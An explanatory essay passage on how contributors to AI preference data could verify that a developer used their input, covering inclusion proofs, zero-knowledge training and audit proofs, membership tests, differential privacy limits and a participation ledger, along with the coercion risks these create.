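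As in an election, these checks don't expose invented participants, so someone also has to check who took part.

### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

Election votes can be counted in any order without changing the total, but training an AI model on the same records in a different order produces a slightly different model. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch of records, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones. To repeat the calculation, an outsider needs the starting weights, the order of the records, all the settings and a great deal of computing power.

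Developers also change the data before training. If a developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, the training data will omit the choices of the 49 people who prefer B to C, even though the developer counted them to find the majority. If the developer gives some people less weight, their records may be present but have little effect. To follow her input through these steps, Dana would need a commitment to the original data and proof that the developer applied its stated filters to it.

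Most models go through several rounds of training. A developer might fit a reward model to everyone's comparisons, use it to train the assistant, and then train the assistant again to be more cautious about politics. The last round could remove the effect of the 40 people who want a clear position, even if the developer made no mistakes in the earlier ones. The developer could also show auditors one model and give users another, perhaps a smaller one that costs less to run.

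### Inclusion proofs

A hash tree lets a developer commit to a large dataset by publishing one short number. The developer puts each record through a hash function together with a random number. Four records, from Dana, Eli, Farah and a fourth person, produce four hashes: d, e, f and g. The developer hashes d and e together to get de, and f and g to get fg, then hashes de and fg together and publishes the result, called the root.

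To prove that the tree contains Dana's record, the developer gives her e and fg. She hashes her record to get d, combines it with e to get de, and combines that with fg. If the result matches the published root, the tree contains her record exactly as she has it. The developer can't change the record later and keep the same root, because with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

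With four records, each participant's proof needs two hashes, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. With 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, a proof needs 20 hashes, which take 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The random number protects Dana's privacy. A comparison has only two possible answers, so without the random number, anyone who knew the prompt and the other details in the record could hash both versions and see which one matched.

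Dana's device should choose the random number. Otherwise the developer could carry out a clash attack, in which it stores a single record for both Dana and another person who gave the same answer, and gives them the same proof.

Everyone also has to see the same root, and the developer has to publish it before training starts. Otherwise the developer could show Dana a tree that contains her record and train on a dataset that doesn't. Even a correct inclusion proof doesn't show that the developer trained on the data.

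### Proving how a model was trained

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) describe a system intended to fill this gap. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The developer has to convince an auditor that a released model came from a public starting model, through a declared procedure and a committed dataset, without revealing the data. The process has four stages:

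1. **Commit to the data.** The developer publishes the root of a hash tree over the dataset, a hash of the starting model, and a hash of a document listing the data sources, filters and training settings. An outside registry can record all three before training starts.
2. **Fix the sampling.** A declared rule selects the batch of records for each training step. In the public version, anyone can work out the selection from a published random seed. In the private version, the selection stays secret and the developer proves only that every selected record belongs to the tree.
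3. **Prove each update.** A zero-knowledge proof shows that the developer calculated the model's outputs, the penalty and the change in the weights correctly, within a stated margin for rounding. Each proof includes hashes of the model before and after the step. The end of one step must match the start of the next, so the developer can't skip a step.
4. **Combine the proofs.** Software merges the proofs for individual steps until only one is left for the auditor to check.

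To keep the proofs manageable, the developer leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them, a method called LoRA. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA represents a change to that layer as the product of two thin matrices. At rank 8, one matrix is 4,096 by 8 and the other is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent of the original number.

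On a server with several large graphics processors, proving one step with texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Merging 10,000 step proofs took another 8.7 minutes on four processors. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in under 0.2 seconds. Proof-friendly arithmetic made the model 2 to 3 per cent worse at predicting text on a standard measure. When the researchers changed the learning rate partway through, the proof failed, as it should.

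The larger of the two main datasets had 200,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Going through it in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, which would take about 15 hours to prove at rank 8 if the server proves them one after another. This would be feasible for a company that wanted to prove one important round of training.

However, Akgül and colleagues don't name the model they trained or give its size, which makes their method's computing requirements hard to judge. They conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every training step of a large language model in the straightforward way is impractical with current techniques. They cite an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Their own method takes 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations in evaluating,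 not training, a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Akgül and colleagues' complete training step would take less time than this, which is surprising even with LoRA. The difference may come from hardware, proof methods or a much smaller model.

### What a training proof would tell Dana

A valid proof of this kind wouldn't necessarily show that training used Dana's record. With public sampling, she could calculate the batches from the seed and look for her record. With private sampling, she would learn only that every record in the batches came from the committed dataset. If the declared rule uses each record once, training must have used hers. If the rule draws records at random, puts each one back before the next draw, and makes as many draws as there are records, training never uses about 37 per cent of them.

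A developer that could try many seeds in private might pick one that left out the people it disagreed with. The seed should therefore come from a source the developer doesn't control, and only after the developer has committed to the data.

The system can also prove that no category of records exceeded a declared ceiling. A developer could treat each person as a category, to prove that nobody's records exceeded the ceiling. But this would not help someone whose records the developer never used, since zero is below any ceiling.

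The proof starts from the committed dataset, so it can't detect comparisons that the developer invented or threw away earlier. It also takes the starting model as given, including any slant its answers already have on basic income. The experiments used example responses rather than people's comparisons, and Akgül and colleagues mention preference training only as a possible extension. To cover standard RLHF, a developer would need to prove the training of the reward model and then of the assistant.

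### A cheaper proof with a narrower claim

In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) avoid most of the cost by not proving the training steps. In their main setting, an authority such as a hospital signs a summary of an approved dataset, including the root of its hash tree. A company fine-tunes a model on the data and commits to the difference between the old and new weights. When a user asks a question, the company proves three things about this commitment:

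- The hospital's signature on the summary is valid.
- The committed difference really is the new weights minus the old ones.
- The company has correctly calculated a set of check values from the difference, using numbers tied to the signed summary.

It also hashes the dataset's committed summary, the question and the answer together, so that it can't reuse the proof for another question. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. Producing a proof on a laptop took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. The paper gives identical timings for models with 8, 16 and 32 layers and for one, two and three datasets, so the timings need confirmation.

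The algorithm doesn't establish Namazi and colleagues' claim that a model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to the approved data. A company could train on other data and then calculate the check values from the resulting weights and the hospital's signed summary. All three proofs would still work. The formal definition of a forgery covers only signatures on datasets that the hospital never approved, so the security theorem doesn't rule out this kind of cheating.

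The method also assumes that the authority is honest. In a consultation, the developer usually collects the data itself, so an independent body would have to sign it. The signature would be evidence that the dataset was genuine, but Dana would still need to trust the developer to train on it.

### Proving what the finished model does

Other proofs concern the model's behaviour instead of its history. According to Liang and colleagues, systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT can prove that a committed model produced a particular output. If a company attached such a proof to an answer, users could confirm that the answer came from the model that auditors had examined. ZKPROV doesn't let users confirm this, because a company could put any text into the hash as the answer.

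Liang and colleagues propose a way to audit a whole model without revealing its weights. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a set of texts. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer calculates the score and proves that it is correct.

The time needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second for texts of 512 tokens. These are measurements of separate operations, and the proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights.

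An auditor could use this method to measure the probability the model gives to answers A, B and C, and compare the result with what the developer promised. That would be valuable evidence, but it wouldn't show where the model's preferences came from, because the same result could come from training on the 100 people's rankings or from the developer's own instructions.

Identifying a model by its fingerprints takes fewer resources. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) describes a system from Sentient, which develops models that a community is supposed to own. The developers train a model to give preset responses to thousands of secret prompts. An owner can send one of these prompts to a public chatbot, and a matching response is evidence that the chatbot uses their model or a model derived from it.

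About 4,000 fingerprints survived further fine-tuning in one test. This durability helps owners catch someone who copies their model, but it makes fingerprints less useful for checking public input. A company could remove people's preferences through further training, and the fingerprints might still match.

### Looking for one person's influence in the model

Dana could try to check without these proofs by looking for traces of her input in the finished model. The most direct test is to train the model again without her records and compare the two versions. For the reward model fitted to the 100 rankings, removing her records would increase B's lead over C from 0.08 to about 0.09. But training a large model twice on the same data can also produce different results, because the starting values and the order of the records vary. The developer would have to train many models with and without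 her records to separate their effect from this variation.

Influence estimates try to predict the result without retraining. The standard formula for removing one of n records is

change in output ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ describes how the record's penalty changes as the weights change, and ∇f describes how the chosen output changes. H is a table of numbers describing how the average penalty curves around the final weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum where small changes behave predictably. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in 2020 that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

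Membership tests have a simpler aim, which is to determine whether training included a particular record. Most rely on models' tendency to predict text from their training data more accurately than similar text that wasn't in it. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several such tests on language models with up to 12 billion weights, and found that in most cases the tests barely beat random guessing. The audit method from Liang and colleagues could prove how well a model predicts Dana's text, but this would only make the test's input trustworthy, not make the test more accurate.

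In another 2024 paper, Jie Zhang and co-authors argue that ordinary membership tests can't prove that a model used someone's data. Measuring how often a test gives false alarms requires models trained the same way but without the record, which an outsider doesn't have. They recommend planting random text instead. Dana could pick one of 1,000 equally plausible phrases at random and put it in a written comment. If the developer never used the comment, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will assign her phrase a higher probability than the other 999.

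A person who only clicks on one of two answers can't include a random phrase. If 60 people prefer B to A on the same prompt, their clicks all supply the same information. The model's behavior might show that many people chose B, but it can't show whether Eli's record was one of the 60 or the developer replaced it with a copy of someone else's.

### The limit set by differential privacy

Some developers deliberately prevent such tests from working. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one record can't change the likely results of training by much. Developers usually achieve it by limiting each record's effect and adding random noise. Take any two datasets that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results. The guarantee is

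P(result in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the record)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. To apply this to a membership test, let S be all the models for which the test returns "used", meaning that training used Dana's record. Suppose the test returns "used" 5 per cent of the time when training didn't use the record. When training did use it, the test can return "used" at most e^ε × 5 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.1, this is 1.105 × 5, or about 5.5 per cent. The test is almost useless because this is barely more than 5 per cent.

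| ε | Highest possible detection rate with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% |

(For ε = 3, the limit comes from applying the same inequality to the verdict "not used".)

These limits hold regardless of computing power or access to the weights, but only for training that satisfies the guarantee. A high limit doesn't mean that a good test exists. The limits also depend on the unit the guarantee protects. If it covers single records and Dana supplied three comparisons, the limit for detecting all three together at ε = 0.1 rises to about 6.7 per cent.

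Dana's comparisons still enter the calculation under differential privacy, and together with thousands of others they can change the model. But the guarantee hides whether any one person took part, which is what she wants to confirm. Evidence that the developer counted her therefore has to come from the process, for example from an inclusion proof and a proof of training. Dana can hold an inclusion proof without making the model less private, although anyone she shows it to will know that she took part.

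### A ledger of contributions and changes

Proofs of training suit large numbers of similar records, but they are less helpful when an organiser uses a participant's written suggestion to change a rule. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger for this kind of input.

The ledger links each contribution to any change it prompted, and each change to a test that others can repeat. Suppose residents point out that an image generator leaves wheelchair-accessible paths out of its pictures of public spaces. The organisers record the complaint, along with the terms of consent and payment. When the developers change the system, they cite the complaint and add a test, which is a set of prompts with instructions for judging the results. They repeat the test on every new version so that somebody will notice if an update undoes the improvement.

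Dana's request for an assistant that takes a position could go through the same steps. If the developer changed its written principles in response, the ledger would link her comment to the new wording and to a test with questions about basic income. If the developer rejected her request, she could see that no change cited it. She couldn't learn either outcome from a proof of inclusion.

The ledger also has two optional features. Capability Vouchers let an authorised community representative ask an organisation to pause a function or require it to pass certain tests first. Participation Credits record when a contribution remains useful, such as when a test someone suggested catches a fault, so that the organisation can pay for the contribution.

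The links record what the system's maintainers say they changed and why. They don't prove that a comment caused a change, and a developer could cite a popular comment to justify a change it had already decided to make. Hashes can reveal whether someone has rewritten old entries, but not whether the entries were true or complete when written.

Mushkani compared the proposal with documents from four urban projects, and looked for five kinds of information.

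| Project | What participants contributed | Recruitment | Payment | Links from contributions to changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAI, Mid-Space and LIVS | Prompts and ratings for images of public spaces in Montreal | Reported | Not specified | Partial |
| EVADIA+ | Consultation input for a planning tool | Partial | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI-EDI-Space and Street Review | Interviews and ratings of street photographs | Reported | Not specified | Partial |
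| WeDesign+ | 440 prompts for urban designs, from a workshop with 29 people | Reported | Reported | Partial |

All four projects gave only partial information about the other two subjects, people's roles and the terms of consent and privacy. None fully documented which contributions led to which changes, which a participant would need to know to find out what happened to their input. The comparison used only documents, so the projects may have kept better records privately.

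Nobody has yet shown that the ledger works in practice. Mushkani checked that its data format could hold sample entries, but does not report using the ledger in a working public service. The records would take time to maintain, and organisations might concentrate on filling in the fields instead of giving participants any power.

### What participants can check at present

Some existing projects offer parts of these checks. HABERMOLT helps with the first. OpenAI published the responses to its 2025 survey, so participants could look for entries that match their own, much like looking up a vote in a list without names. Finding a match doesn't show what the company did with the response. Sentient's system lets owners recognise their model, but Oh and colleagues describe no way for contributors to confirm that training used their data.

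None of the published accounts of these projects, Anthropic's constitution experiment or the four urban projects describes a system that gives participants all three checks. These are a few well-documented cases rather than the result of a systematic search of deployed systems, so other organisations may offer more.

### Secrecy and pressure

An inclusion proof can also serve as a receipt. Dana could prove what she submitted by handing over her random number, as with a Helios vote. A company that wanted AI models to favour its products could pay people for favourable rankings and demand these proofs. An employer could require staff to show what they submitted.

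This matters more for political questions such as basic income, and for anyone who reports a fault in a system that their employer or local authority uses, than for paid annotators on routine tasks, whose employer already sees their work. Mushkani warns that a ledger could help organisations track participants and punish dissent, and that payments could pressure people to take part. Pseudonyms and restricted access would reduce the first risk but make the ledger harder for outsiders to audit. A permanent record may also conflict with a participant's right to withdraw.

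The developer could use the mixing method from elections and train only on the shuffled, anonymous judgements. To be receipt-free, the system would also have to stop participants from revealing how they encrypted their answers.

Mixing works best when each comparison is mixed separately. Some aggregation methods need each person's comparisons kept together, but a long set of answers can identify someone, as a long ranked ballot can. There are 1,048,576 ways to answer 20 two-way comparisons, enough for a buyer to give each seller a different pattern. A developer must therefore choose between learning more about each person's preferences and protecting people from this kind of pressure.

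### Proof of inclusion and the choice of rule

A more basic objection is that these proofs could make an unfair decision look legitimate. A developer might commit in advance to choosing B unless at least 90 of the 100 people prefer the same alternative. It could then include every ranking, apply this rule correctly and prove that it had done both. B would win even though 51 people prefer C, and the developer could truthfully say that it had counted everyone. Mushkani raises a similar concern about organisations that use participation to justify decisions they have already made.

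The objection is right that correct counting doesn't justify a rule. But a proof requires the developer to state the rule precisely and in advance, including any filters and weights the proof covers. People can then object to the 90-person threshold, which they might otherwise never have heard of. Secret or vague rules are harder to challenge, so the proof is still worth having as long as the developer doesn't present it as evidence that people consented to the rule.

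Its usefulness to critics also depends on what the developer publishes. If the developer releases the anonymous rankings, anyone can recount them and find that plurality would choose A and pairwise majority would choose C. If it releases only a zero-knowledge proof that B won under the developer's rule, nobody else can make that comparison. A developer that needs to keep the rankings secret could instead prove the result under each of several rules, so participants could see how much the choice of rule affected the outcome.
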